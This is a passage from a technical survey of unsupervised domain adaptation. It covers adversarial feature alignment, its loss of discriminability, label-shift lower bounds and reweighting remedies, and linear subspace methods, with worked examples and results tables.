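where S_b measures how far the class means scatter around the overall mean and S_w how far examples scatter around their own class mean. Two balanced classes at ±1 with standard deviation 0.5 have a ratio of 1/0.25 = 4. If the classes move in to ±0.5 and keep their spread, the ratio falls to 1. Stretching or shrinking the whole coordinate changes both scatters equally and leaves the ratio alone, which is useful here because the final classifier could undo such a change anyway. Chen and colleagues took the largest value the criterion could reach, on the four tasks between the Amazon pictures and each of the two cameras.

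The other test measured the error on each domain of a small neural network trained on the features with the true labels of both domains. The sum of the two errors estimates the best joint error, which the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues did not measure. On both tests, the DANN features were less discriminable than those of the network without an adversary.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the features. If the columns of a matrix F are the feature vectors of many examples, the decomposition F = UΣVᵀ gives perpendicular directions in feature space, the columns of U, ordered by how strongly the data extend along them. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure these strengths. They computed the decomposition separately for source and target, then measured the angle between the strongest source direction and the strongest target direction, between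 the second strongest of each, and so on.

Only the directions with the largest singular values tended to line up across domains. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few strong directions account for most of what adversarial training transfers. They also conclude that the training over-penalises the other directions, which "embody rich structures crucial for discriminability".

The tests of discriminability are more convincing than the explanation. Chen and colleagues scale the largest singular value to 1 before comparing, so the others can look smaller either because they shrank or because the largest grew. Pairing directions by rank can also mislead. If the source has strengths of 1.00 and 0.99 along two directions and the target has 0.99 and 1.00 along the same two, ranking pairs each source direction with a target direction at right angles to it, even though the two domains occupy the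 same plane.

### Penalising the strongest directions

Their remedy, Batch Spectral Penalization or BSP, adds a third loss to the DANN objective:

L_bsp = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (σ²_s,i + σ²_t,i)

The penalty is a sum over the k largest singular values of the source batch and of the target batch. Shrinking these values strengthens the other directions relative to the top k. Adding the penalty to DANN raised average accuracy on Office-31 from 82.2% to 87.7%. The largest gain was on the Amazon-to-webcam task, from 82.0% to 93.0%. Accuracy on the webcam-to-Amazon task rose from 67.4% to 73.0%.

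These gains may overstate the method's benefit. Chen and colleagues list the same DANN accuracies as Long and colleagues' earlier comparison, which took baseline results from the original papers where the protocol matched. Park and Lee (2021), in *Information-theoretic regularization for Multi-source Domain Adaptation*, retrained the competing methods with the same network architecture and optimiser settings. They pooled all the domains except the target into a single source, so their tasks differ from those of Chen and colleagues. The penalty raised the DANN's average accuracy from 87.5% to 88.7% on Office-31, and from 69.4% to 71.3% on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles.

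Park and Lee's Office-Home results also show adversarial alignment doing harm.

| Target domain | Source only | DANN | DANN with BSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 64.6% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Clip art | 52.3% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| Product pictures | 77.6% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Real-world photographs | 80.7% | 78.8% | 79.9% |

The DANN did much better than no adaptation on clip art but slightly worse on the other three domains. With the penalty, it beat the unadapted network on every domain except real-world photographs.

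Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the penalty works by preserving class information in weak directions, because limiting singular values can also act as ordinary regularisation. *Feature Transformation Ensemble Model with Batch Spectral Regularization for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2020) penalises all the singular values to stop a network overfitting its source data. It also cites earlier work in which penalising the *smaller* ones helped when fine-tuning a pretrained network on a new labelled task, so weak directions are not always worth preserving. Raab (2020), in *Bridging Adversarial and Statistical Domain Transfer via Spectral Adaptation Networks*, adds a different loss that makes the singular values of the source and target features similar, which also brings their second-order statistics closer.

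### Other networks and tasks

Park and Lee measured the same concentration using the entropy of the normalised singular values, which is high when many directions have similar strength and low when a few dominate. The entropy fell during adversarial training, and they warn that this may make the features less rich, particularly in the early stages. They therefore used a spectral penalty that fades during training. Adding it to their method raised the average from 90.9% to 91.3% on Office-31 and from 73.1% to 74.1% on Office-Home.

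Yoo, Chung and Kwak (2022), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for One-stage Object Detector using Offsets to Bounding Box*, repeated the singular-value and angle measurements on a network that detects cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. The source images showed clear weather, and the target images were similar scenes with artificial fog. They compared the 20 largest singular values of the target features across five models. In the model that aligned all features adversarially, one singular value was far larger than the rest, while in a model trained on true target labels the values fell off much more gently. The aligned model also had the better match between source and target directions, so both earlier findings held here.

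Although full alignment lost the weaker directions, it raised the detection score in fog from 20.4 to 37.5 out of 100, closing about two thirds of the gap to the 45.6 reached by training on target labels. Yoo and colleagues' method, which aligns features separately according to their distance from the object's edges, kept a less steep spectrum and reached 44.8. When the source was driving footage from a different camera and cars were the only class, full alignment lowered the score from 44.2 to 43.1.

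Yoo and colleagues decomposed the raw features without first subtracting the average. If the average feature vector is far from zero, the strongest direction will lie close to it, and a dominant first singular value will partly reflect the size of that average rather than how the examples differ. The spectrum is therefore only an indirect sign of lost class information, and Yoo and colleagues did not add a test like Chen and colleagues' joint classifier.

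All of these spectra come from convolutional networks. Image classifiers now often start from pretrained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches and may preserve weak directions better or worse. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe that in many methods class labels come only from the source, while target examples enter mainly through the alignment loss. Their method therefore adds a contrastive loss on both domains, which draws altered copies of the same picture together and pushes different pictures apart. This encourages target features to stay distinct without relying on source labels. With a vision transformer, the method beat the plain transformer on four of six Office-31 tasks and five of six Office-Home tasks. These accuracy results are only indirect evidence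 about weak directions, because they don't show what the adversary alone does to a transformer's features.

### Does conditioning on the class repair it?

Long and colleagues argued that the problem arises because the discriminator doesn't receive class information. Their conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) gives the discriminator the outer product f ⊗ g, where f is the feature vector and g is the label classifier's vector of predicted probabilities. With C classes, this product consists of C copies of f, each multiplied by the probability of one class. If the classifier is certain, only the copy for the predicted class is nonzero, so the discriminator can apply a different rule to each class.

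Suppose the source classes are at ±1 and the target classes at ±0.5, balanced in both domains. Both overall means are 0, so a linear discriminator that receives only f cannot tell the domains apart. If the predictions g are correct, the positive-class component of f ⊗ g averages 0.5 in the source and 0.25 in the target. A linear discriminator on f ⊗ g can detect that difference, and its reversed gradient moves each target class outward, toward the matching source class. When Long and colleagues concatenated f and g instead of multiplying them, the gain disappeared.

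Wrong predictions put an example's features into the wrong class's copy. One variant, CDAN+E, therefore weights each example by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction. With 31 classes, the weight ranges from about 1.03 (1 + 1/31) for a completely uncertain prediction to 2 for a certain one. Completely uncertain predictions still count about half as much as certain ones, and confident mistakes get the full weight.

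The table gives accuracies on Office-31, all with ResNet-50. The averages also include the two easy tasks between the cameras.

| Method | Amazon to webcam | Amazon to SLR | SLR to Amazon | Webcam to Amazon | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.4% | 68.9% | 62.5% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| DANN | 82.0% | 79.7% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 82.2% |
| CDAN | 93.1% | 89.8% | 70.1% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
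| CDAN+E | 94.1% | 92.9% | 71.0% | 69.3% | 87.7% |
| DANN with BSP | 93.0% | 90.0% | 71.9% | 73.0% | 87.7% |
| CDAN with BSP | 93.3% | 93.0% | 73.6% | 72.6% | 88.5% |

Conditioning helps a lot when Amazon is the source, but from webcam to Amazon it adds only 0.6 points to the DANN, whereas the spectral penalty adds 5.6. The penalty also adds 4.6 points to CDAN on the same task, so conditioning doesn't repair all of the damage. On average, conditioning alone adds 4.4 points and the penalty alone adds 5.5, but together they add only 6.3, so their benefits overlap. Conditioning helped more on Office-Home, which has more than twice as many classes as Office-31. CDAN reached 63.8% there, compared with 57.6% for the DANN.

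Conditioning does not remove the problem of label shift. With true labels y, each entry in the average of f ⊗ y is a class mean multiplied by that class's share of the examples, although Long and colleagues describe the entries as the class means alone. In the label-shift example, the positive entry is 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, even though the positive class has the same mean in both. The discriminator can still use this difference, and weakening s still helps the extractor confuse the discriminator.

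The same classifier computes the predictions g from f in both domains, so g adds no information about the domain beyond what f contains. The product f ⊗ g consists of C copies of f, each scaled by one class probability, and these copies sum to f because the probabilities sum to one. The distributions of f ⊗ g therefore match across domains exactly when the distributions of f do. Conditioning on g changes how training proceeds and what a discriminator of limited power can detect, but with a perfect discriminator, CDAN and DANN both require the distributions of f to match.

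## What is proved about perfectly aligned features

Training never makes two feature distributions exactly equal, so when alignment fails in an experiment, stronger alignment might still have worked. Several theorems remove this uncertainty by assuming perfect alignment and showing what error remains.

### A perfect alignment that ruins every classifier

In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues mentioned in the first section, each input is a single number. The rule "positive if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2" correctly labels every example in both domains. The feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

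| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, spread evenly | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Positive inputs | −1/2 to 0 | 1 to 3/2 |
| Features after the map | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive features | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |

The features have the same distribution in both domains, so every measure of divergence is zero. But the source and target labels are opposites at every feature value. Any prediction is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so a classifier's source error and target error add up to 1. For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy on the source has 1% accuracy on the target.

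Mapping target inputs to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. The target features would again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the positive ones would lie in the upper half, as in the source. Both maps have zero divergence and allow zero source error, so a developer without target labels cannot tell which one works on the target.

The harmful map preserves the information about the label within each domain, so a classifier retrained with true target labels would make no mistakes on the target domain. But the map erases the difference between some source and target examples with opposite labels. For example, it sends both −0.75, a negative source example, and 1.25, a positive target example, to 0.25.

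Jiao and colleagues support their 2026 method with a lemma that the best classifier for the source is also the best for the target. The proof assumes that both domains have the same distribution of features and the same distribution of labels given the features. Marginal alignment works directly only on the first assumption, which the counterexample satisfies while violating the second at every point.

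Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that makes the second requirement explicit. The target error is at most the source error, plus a divergence between the domains, plus the rate at which the two domains' correct labelling rules disagree. That rate is 1 in the aligned feature space of the counterexample. Like the best joint error, it can't be measured without target labels.

### Why unequal class shares force errors

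The counterexample is one hand-made case. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound covers every feature map, provided that the classes are more common in one domain than in the other. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P log₂(P/M) over all outcomes. D runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. Its square root, d, obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

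Write Y for the true labels, Ŷ for the classifier's predictions and Z for the features, with s and t for source and target. Going from the source labels to the target labels by way of the predictions gives

d(Yₛ, Yₜ) ≤ d(Yₛ, Ŷₛ) + d(Ŷₛ, Ŷₜ) + d(Ŷₜ, Yₜ)

The middle term is at most d(Zₛ, Zₜ). If a fair coin picks the domain and one example is drawn from it, D is the number of bits of information the example gives about the coin. The prediction is computed from the feature alone, so by the data-processing inequality it can't give more information about the coin than the feature does.

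Each outer term is at most the square root of the error rate in that domain. With two classes, D is at most the gap between the share of positive labels and the share of positive predictions, and each mistake changes that gap by at most one example. Therefore

d(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d(Zₛ, Zₜ) ≤ √εₛ + √εₜ ≤ √(2(εₛ + εₜ))

Squaring and halving gives the theorem, which holds whenever the label distance is at least the feature distance:

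εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ (d(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d(Zₛ, Zₜ))²

Suppose that half of the source examples and 90% of the target examples are positive. The average label distribution is then 70/30, D is about 0.147 bits and d is about 0.383. If the features match perfectly, the joint error is at least ½ × 0.147, or about 7%. If the source error is also zero, the second-to-last step gives a target error of at least 14.7%.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) proves a much stronger result for this case. With exact alignment and zero source error, the target error is at least the difference between the domains' class shares, which is 40% in this example. When the feature distributions are identical, a classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both domains. If it is always right on the source, it predicts "positive" half the time, so it must miss at least 40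 of the 90 positives in every 100 target examples. Allowing some source error can't bring the sum of the two errors below 40%, because each percentage point the classifier adds to its share of positive predictions to suit the target adds at least one point of source error.

Zhao and colleagues show in a corollary that using a separate feature network for each domain doesn't avoid the problem either, because the proof uses only the final features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN.

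Neither the bound nor the count accounts for the error in the counterexample. Its classes are balanced in both domains, so the label distance and the gap in class shares are zero. This makes the guaranteed minimum joint error zero, while the true joint error is 1. Unequal class shares are therefore enough to make perfect alignment fail, but it can also fail when the shares are equal.

### Training past the best point

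Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction by training a standard DANN to classify images of the ten digits. The images came from MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They converted every image to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels and used the same small network with two convolutional layers throughout. On all four source-target pairs that they plotted, target accuracy rose and then fell, as described in the first section, and the straight line fitted to each accuracy curve sloped downward.

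The class proportions already differ somewhat between these collections. To widen the gap, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set. In a second test, they kept only zeros and ones in both sets and removed 70% of the source zeros. The decline, averaged over five runs, was more pronounced on both tasks.

The change in class shares is large enough to make this plausible. If all digits were equally common beforehand, the thinning cuts the first five from half of the source to 23%, and by the counting argument, a perfectly aligned network with no source errors would misclassify at least 27% of the target. The curves fit the theorem but don't prove that label shift caused the decline. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how closely the features matched at each point, and an adversary can do other damage during long training, such as flattening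 the weaker directions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues later ran a more direct test, changing only the treatment of class shares.

### Overlap is enough

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, argue that equal distributions are the wrong goal even in favourable cases. The support of a distribution is the region where it has any density. Suppose that the domains differ only by covariate shift, and that wherever target inputs occur, the source density is at least some positive ε. A developer can then weight each source example by

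w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

and the weighted source error approaches the target error as the data grow. In a region where the target is three times as dense as the source, each source example counts three times. The two distributions can be as different as they like within the shared region, although very large weights make the estimate noisy.

Without overlap, no method can succeed unless it makes further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches the argument with two target problems whose labelling rules agree wherever there are source examples and are opposite elsewhere. A learner receives the same data for both problems, so it returns the same classifier. If a third of the target lies where there are no source examples, the classifier's errors there add up to one third over the two problems, so its error is at least one sixth on one of them.

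Johansson and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly invariant feature fails on the target domain. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is the sign of the second. The coordinates have opposite signs in the source and equal signs in the target. Either coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. But the first is a label-flipping feature, so a classifier trained on it in the source gets every target example wrong.

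The common measures of divergence don't distinguish missing overlap from harmless differences in density. Johansson and colleagues compare a pair of distributions in which the source covers the whole target but has a different shape with a pair in which the source leaves part of the target uncovered. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel is smaller for the second pair, so minimising it would favour the pair on which adaptation can't be guaranteed. They propose a measure that counts only the excess target mass where the source density is below ε. With ε at 0.2, it is 0 for the covered pair and 0.33 for the other.

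Their bound on the target error has three parts:

εₜ ≤ weighted source error + uncovered target mass + η

The last term, η, compares the classifier's actual error on the target features with the error it would have if the labels followed the source's rule for the same feature values. A developer can estimate the first two terms of the bound, but estimating η requires target labels. In the counterexample, a classifier with no source errors has a weighted source error of 0, no uncovered target mass, and an η of 1, so η accounts for the whole failure.

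If the feature map is invertible, so that no two inputs share a feature vector, η is zero. But such a map cannot make the source cover any part of the target that it didn't already cover. Two domains that don't overlap in input space can overlap in feature space only if the network merges some of their inputs, and merging can increase η. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that η is smaller when the map is close to invertible, and offer this as a justification for reconstruction losses, which train a second network to recover the input from the features.

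Their experiments used MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. Since the source then covers the target, a network trained on the source alone should do well. The DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed from the target. When the target digits had photographic backgrounds, the DANN helped until enough digits were missing, and then did no better than a network trained only on the source.

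Johansson and colleagues then froze the DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features still contained the information needed to classify target examples, but the source classifier was using it incorrectly. In Chen and colleagues' Office-31 tests, by contrast, alignment made the refitted classifier worse. Johansson and colleagues' digit task is easy, and removing some digits makes it easier, so their refitted classifier may not have needed much from the directions that adversarial training weakens.

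### Allowing the densities to differ

Exact alignment requires the ratio pₜ(z) / pₛ(z) to equal 1 at every feature value. Wu and colleagues relax this and penalise the network only where the ratio exceeds 1 + β, for a constant β that the developer chooses. The relaxation is asymmetric because the source can have many examples where the target has few or none, but the network is penalised if target examples are too concentrated where source examples are scarce.

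If the classes are well separated and split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, the correct arrangement has a target-to-source density ratio of 1.8 among the positive examples and 0.2 among the negative ones. A β of 0.8 therefore permits it, but a smaller β forces errors. At 0.5, a classifier that is always right on the source can label at most 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the target positive, so it misses at least 15 of the 90 positives in every hundred target examples. The developer needs some idea of the target class shares to choose β well.

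Training may not find the right arrangement even when the penalty permits it. With β at 0.8, the penalty is also zero if only 10% of the target lands among the source's positive examples. Wu and colleagues' guarantee therefore adds a connectedness condition on the inputs. Roughly, chains of nearby inputs must link the target examples of each class to source examples of the same class, and the network must not map nearby inputs far apart. The counterexample violates the connectedness condition because an empty gap from 0 to 1 separates its domains.

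Raw images from two different cameras may not satisfy the condition either, and a developer can't check the part about classes without target labels. The condition is still informative because it shows what the theory requires beyond alignment. Something in the inputs themselves must lead a target example to end up beside source examples of its own class. Wu and colleagues report gains over exact alignment on digit images and on a synthetic problem with class shares of 50/50 and 90/10.

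### Reweighting the source classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also assume exact matching, but within each class. Under their assumption, generalised label shift, the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains (conditional invariance), while the class shares may differ. Ordinary label shift is the same assumption applied to the raw inputs, and it rarely holds for, say, computer renderings and photographs.

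Under generalised label shift, the classifier's error rate on each class is the same in both domains. Its overall error in either domain is a weighted average of these rates, so it is at most the worst of them, and the joint error (the sum over the two domains) is at most twice the worst per-class error on the source. A constant feature also satisfies generalised label shift, but some class then has a source error of 100%, so the bound is 200%, which the joint error can never exceed.

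The remedy is to give each source example of class y the weight

w_y = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)

and to match the target features with the weighted source features. For the 50/50 and 90/10 shares, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. If the classes already agree, as in the earlier example with classes at +1 and −1, the weighted source has exactly the target's distribution and the adversary has nothing to remove.

The target shares are unknown, but the classifier's mistakes on the source help to estimate them. Suppose that it is right on 90% of each class. In the source, 45% of all examples are positive ones that it labels positive, and 5% are negative ones that it labels positive. If it labels 82% of the target positive, the weights must satisfy

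0.45 w₊ + 0.05 w₋ = 0.82
0.05 w₊ + 0.45 w₋ = 0.18

and the solution is w₊ = 1.8 and w₋ = 0.2. Taking the predictions at face value would have given 1.64 and 0.36. With many classes and finite data, solving such equations directly is unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the nonnegative weights that come closest to satisfying them. They update the weights after every pass through the data, averaging the new estimate with the old one.

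The calculation is valid only if generalised label shift holds. The matching produces generalised label shift only if the feature space divides into regions, one per class, such that all examples of a class fall in its region in both domains. In the counterexample, the class shares are equal, the weights are 1 and the weighted features match perfectly, but this condition fails because the region with the source's positive examples contains the target's negative ones.

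Training can also get stuck at the wrong weights. Suppose that it starts with all weights at 1 and matches the features perfectly before the weights change. If the classifier makes no source errors, it then labels half of the target positive, and the equations return weights of 1 again, although the true weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove in general that weights are stable once the features match, and point out that this does not imply convergence to the true weights. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises the same concern, that the data may not determine both weights and features when they are learned together.

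In practice, the weights improve early enough to be useful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created strong label shift by keeping only 30% of the examples from the first half of the source classes. The table gives target accuracy for these reduced datasets and for two of the original datasets.

| Data | No adaptation | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
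| Digits, thinned source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA-2017 | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA-2017, thinned source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, thinned source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On the thinned Office-Home data, the ordinary DANN was barely better than no adaptation. On 100 further digit tasks with random subsets of the classes, the reweighted DANN beat the ordinary one every time, and its advantage grew with the divergence between the source and target class shares. The reweighted CDAN beat the ordinary CDAN on 94 of these tasks.

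These are each method's best accuracies at any point in training, which a developer couldn't identify without target labels. Reporting them favours the ordinary DANN, whose accuracy on the thinned digits fell after a few passes through the data, while the reweighted version's kept improving.

The method also weights the classification loss so that every class counts equally. On the thinned digits, adding only that weighting to a DANN raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the adversarial loss, with the true weights, raised it to 94.4%. Most of the drop in accuracy in this setting therefore came from matching the wrong class shares, as the lower bound predicts, and fixing it required no change to the network.

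Generalised label shift may not require representation learning. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) shows that if the features keep all the information in the input about the label, the ratio of the target to the source joint distribution of inputs and labels is a product of two factors, one depending only on the input and the other only on the label. One could then try to estimate these factors directly from unlabelled target data.

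### What the 2024 critique adds

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, start from methods that combine marginal and class-wise alignment. Under label shift, they prove, the two exclude each other unless the features lose information about the classes. With two classes the proof takes one line. Let p₊ and p₋ be the feature distributions of the classes, equal across domains, and let πₛ and πₜ be the positive shares. The overall distributions then differ by

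(πₛ − πₜ)(p₊ − p₋)

which is zero only if the shares agree or the two classes look identical.

Some methods still use both conditional and marginal alignment. *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) studies how to predict where a person is looking, which is a continuous label. It aligns the features given the label, using pseudo-labels for the target, and adds a marginal alignment term because the pseudo-labels are poor at the start of training. If that term compares the target with an unweighted source, it conflicts with the conditional term whenever the distribution of gaze directions differs between domains. It could still help early on, while neither kind of alignment is close to exact.

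Luo and Ren also point out that when class shares differ between source and target, no feature map can make the joint distributions of features and labels agree, because a map changes the features but not the class shares. When classes overlap in feature space, the best decision threshold depends on how common each class is, even after class-wise alignment. In the example with classes at +1 and −1, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.27 cuts the error on the 90/10 target from 2.3% to 1.2%, even though the features are already aligned. They therefore also weight each source class in the training loss by the ratio of its target share to its source share. If the class-wise feature distributions and the weighted class shares both match the target's, the weighted source error equals the target error for every classifier.

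They also prove a result in the other direction, assuming that the (weighted) class shares differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. The disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules, given the features, is then at least a multiple of the information that the features reveal about the domain *within* a class. The counterexample satisfies the assumption, since both differences are zero. Among its positive examples, a feature above 1/2 always comes from the source and one below 1/2 always from the target, so the features reveal one bit. With equally many examples from each domain, the lower bound on the disagreement is also 1, which is both the largest possible value and the true one. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' bound, this one accounts for the counterexample, but it can't be evaluated without target labels.

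Luo and Ren compared the remedies on VisDA-2017 after removing part of the source data from half of the classes. The columns show how much of the source data they kept for those classes.

| Method | 10% kept | 50% kept | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting without alignment | 56.8% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Marginal alignment | 55.3% | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| Class-wise alignment | 65.4% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
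| Class-wise alignment with reweighting | 66.5% | 72.5% | 72.8% |

Marginal alignment did worse than reweighting alone when label shift was strongest and slightly better when it was mild, as the theory suggests. Class-wise alignment made by far the largest difference. Adding the weights gained 1.1 points under the most severe label shift and 1.4 under the mildest, although Luo and Ren write that the weights matter most when the shift is severe.

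Both parts of Luo and Ren's method rely on the model's own predictions for the target. The class-wise comparison uses pseudo-labels, and the weights come from the same kind of equations that Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve. To make the first pseudo-labels more reliable, Luo and Ren train on the source alone for 40 epochs before alignment. In the counterexample, this would help only if the source-trained network labeled most target examples correctly, and the source data alone can't ensure that when there is an empty gap between the domains.

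## Finding an invariant subspace with linear algebra

The theorems about aligned features hold for any feature map, including the simplest kind, a linear projection that keeps some directions of the feature space and drops the rest. Between 2011 and 2015, researchers developed several ways to choose which directions to keep when the features stay fixed during adaptation. Some methods project both domains onto the same directions. Others keep separate directions for each domain and map one set onto the other.

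### Projecting both domains onto shared directions

Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, combine two aims. They want the domains' averages to agree after the projection, and they want the projected data to keep as much variance as possible. One of their applications is working out where a device is inside a building from WiFi signal strengths, which drift over time and differ between devices. Their method, TCA, solves

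minimise tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, K contains the kernel's similarity scores for every pair of examples from the two domains, and W contains the weights that define the new coordinates. The entries of L are 1/nₛ² for two source examples, 1/nₜ² for two target examples and −1/(nₛnₜ) for a mixed pair, which makes the first term the squared distance between the domains' means after the projection. H subtracts the overall mean, so the constraint makes the new coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The solution is the leading eigenvectors of (KLK + μI)⁻¹KHK, so TCA needs no iterative training.

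If the kernel is the dot product, each new coordinate is a·f for some direction a. Any direction with some variance can satisfy the constraint, because W can stretch it to the required size. Minimising the first term under the constraint therefore minimises the squared gap between the domain means divided by the overall variance. A direction of pure noise with equal means in both domains scores zero, as it did under class-wise MMD, and only the penalty μ discourages choosing it.

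Pan and colleagues also state that the distribution of labels given the projected features must match across domains. They cannot enforce this without target labels, so they assume it. A second version of TCA uses the source labels, which helps keep directions that matter for the source task.

In 2013, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues proposed domain invariant projection, which they extended in *Distribution-Matching Embedding for Visual Domain Adaptation* (2016). It solves

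minimise MMD²(WᵀXₛ, WᵀXₜ), subject to WᵀW = I

where the columns of Xₛ and Xₜ are the source and target examples. TCA compares only the means of its final coordinates. Domain invariant projection instead applies a Gaussian kernel after the projection, so it compares the whole distributions of the projected data. This objective has no closed-form solution, and the method searches step by step through the set of all subspaces of a given size.

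The constraint WᵀW = I stops the method from shrinking every example to the origin. But it fixes only the length of the chosen directions, and the basic method does not reward variance. Baktashmotlagh and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the MMD with the Hellinger distance, the integral of (√p − √q)² for two densities p and q. As with the MMD, noise that has the same distribution in both domains has a Hellinger distance of zero.

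### Mapping one domain's directions onto the other's

Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, object that a common projection uses only the features that both domains share. They prefer to keep features that are specific to one domain but correlated with shared ones. Their method runs principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most, on each domain separately. The top k directions become the columns of Xₛ for the source and Xₜ for the target (the same letters now stand for directions, not examples). The method then finds the matrix M that minimises

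‖XₛM − Xₜ‖²

Each target direction has a part inside the source subspace and a part outside it. M = XₛᵀXₜ is the solution because it reproduces the inside part exactly, and no choice of M can reproduce the outside part. A source example f has coordinates MᵀXₛᵀf, and a target example f has coordinates Xₜᵀf. A classifier trained on the source coordinates then labels the target examples.

Subspace alignment can give a lower target error than projecting both domains onto the same direction. Suppose the source classes lie at ±1 on the horizontal axis, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, and the target has the same distribution rotated by 60 degrees. Projecting both domains onto the source's main direction puts the target classes at ±0.5, and the source threshold of 0 misclassifies 16% of the target points. Subspace alignment projects each domain onto its own main direction,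 so the target classes stay at ±1 and the error is 2.3%. M is the cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.5, so the source classes move to ±0.5, but the threshold stays at 0.

However, PCA does not determine which end of an axis is positive. If the target had rotated by 120 degrees, its axis would lie 60 degrees from the source's in the opposite direction. The method would then match the positive end of one axis to the negative end of the other, and 98% of the target predictions would be wrong. The unlabelled data would be symmetrical in either case, so they could not reveal the mistake.

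The geodesic flow kernel, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2012, takes a path between the two subspaces. According to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *When Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Meets Tensor Representations*, it grew out of an earlier method that sampled a finite number of intermediate subspaces along the shortest path from source to target. The kernel adds up all of them. If Φ(t) is the subspace at time t, with the source at t = 0 and the target at t = 1, the similarity of two examples x and y is

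∫₀¹ (Φ(t)ᵀx)·(Φ(t)ᵀy) dt

With one direction per domain and an angle θ between them, this integral is the sum of two terms. The first is the product of the two examples' coordinates along the halfway direction, weighted by ½(1 + sin θ/θ). The second is the product of their coordinates at right angles to it, weighted by ½(1 − sin θ/θ). At 60 degrees, the weights are 0.91 and 0.09. If the two directions coincide, the weights are 1 and 0, and the kernel is the product of the two examples' projections onto the shared direction.

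Two domains can have the same main directions, but their data can still vary by different amounts along them. Sun and Saenko (2015), in *Subspace Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, add a step to both methods to correct this. After mapping the source directions onto the target's, they divide each source coordinate by its standard deviation and multiply it by the target's, which is a form of CORAL inside the subspace. This step is still needed if the original features were scaled to unit variance, because PCA mixes features and produces new variances. The step pairs source and target variances by rank, so the variances match exactly only if each source direction already coincides with the target direction of the same rank.

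### A subspace does not cure label shift

All of these methods compare the domains without labels, so a change in the class mix can mislead them. Adding one coordinate to the two-class example shows how. As before, s is centred on +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with standard deviation 0.5. Positive examples make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The new coordinate d (not the divergence from the theory) also has standard deviation 0.5, and its mean is 0 in the source and 3 in the target for both classes. This shift could be a constant offset that the target device adds.

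The best projection keeps s and drops d. Each class has the same distribution of s in both domains, so s is conditionally invariant, and the source threshold on s misclassifies 2.3% of target examples. But s is not marginally invariant, because its overall mean is 0 in the source and 0.8 in the target.

The domain means differ by the vector (0.8, 3). The domains have equal means along a direction only if it is perpendicular to this vector, and in two dimensions the only such direction is that of (3, −0.8). Scaling (3, −0.8) to length 1 gives (0.966, −0.258), so the new coordinate is 0.966s − 0.258d.

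| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class mean | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Negative class mean | −0.97 | −1.74 |
| Overall mean | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the source threshold | 2.7% | 31% |

The projection uses the device offset to cancel the difference in class mix. It subtracts about 0.77 from every target example, and 35% of the positive class falls below the threshold.

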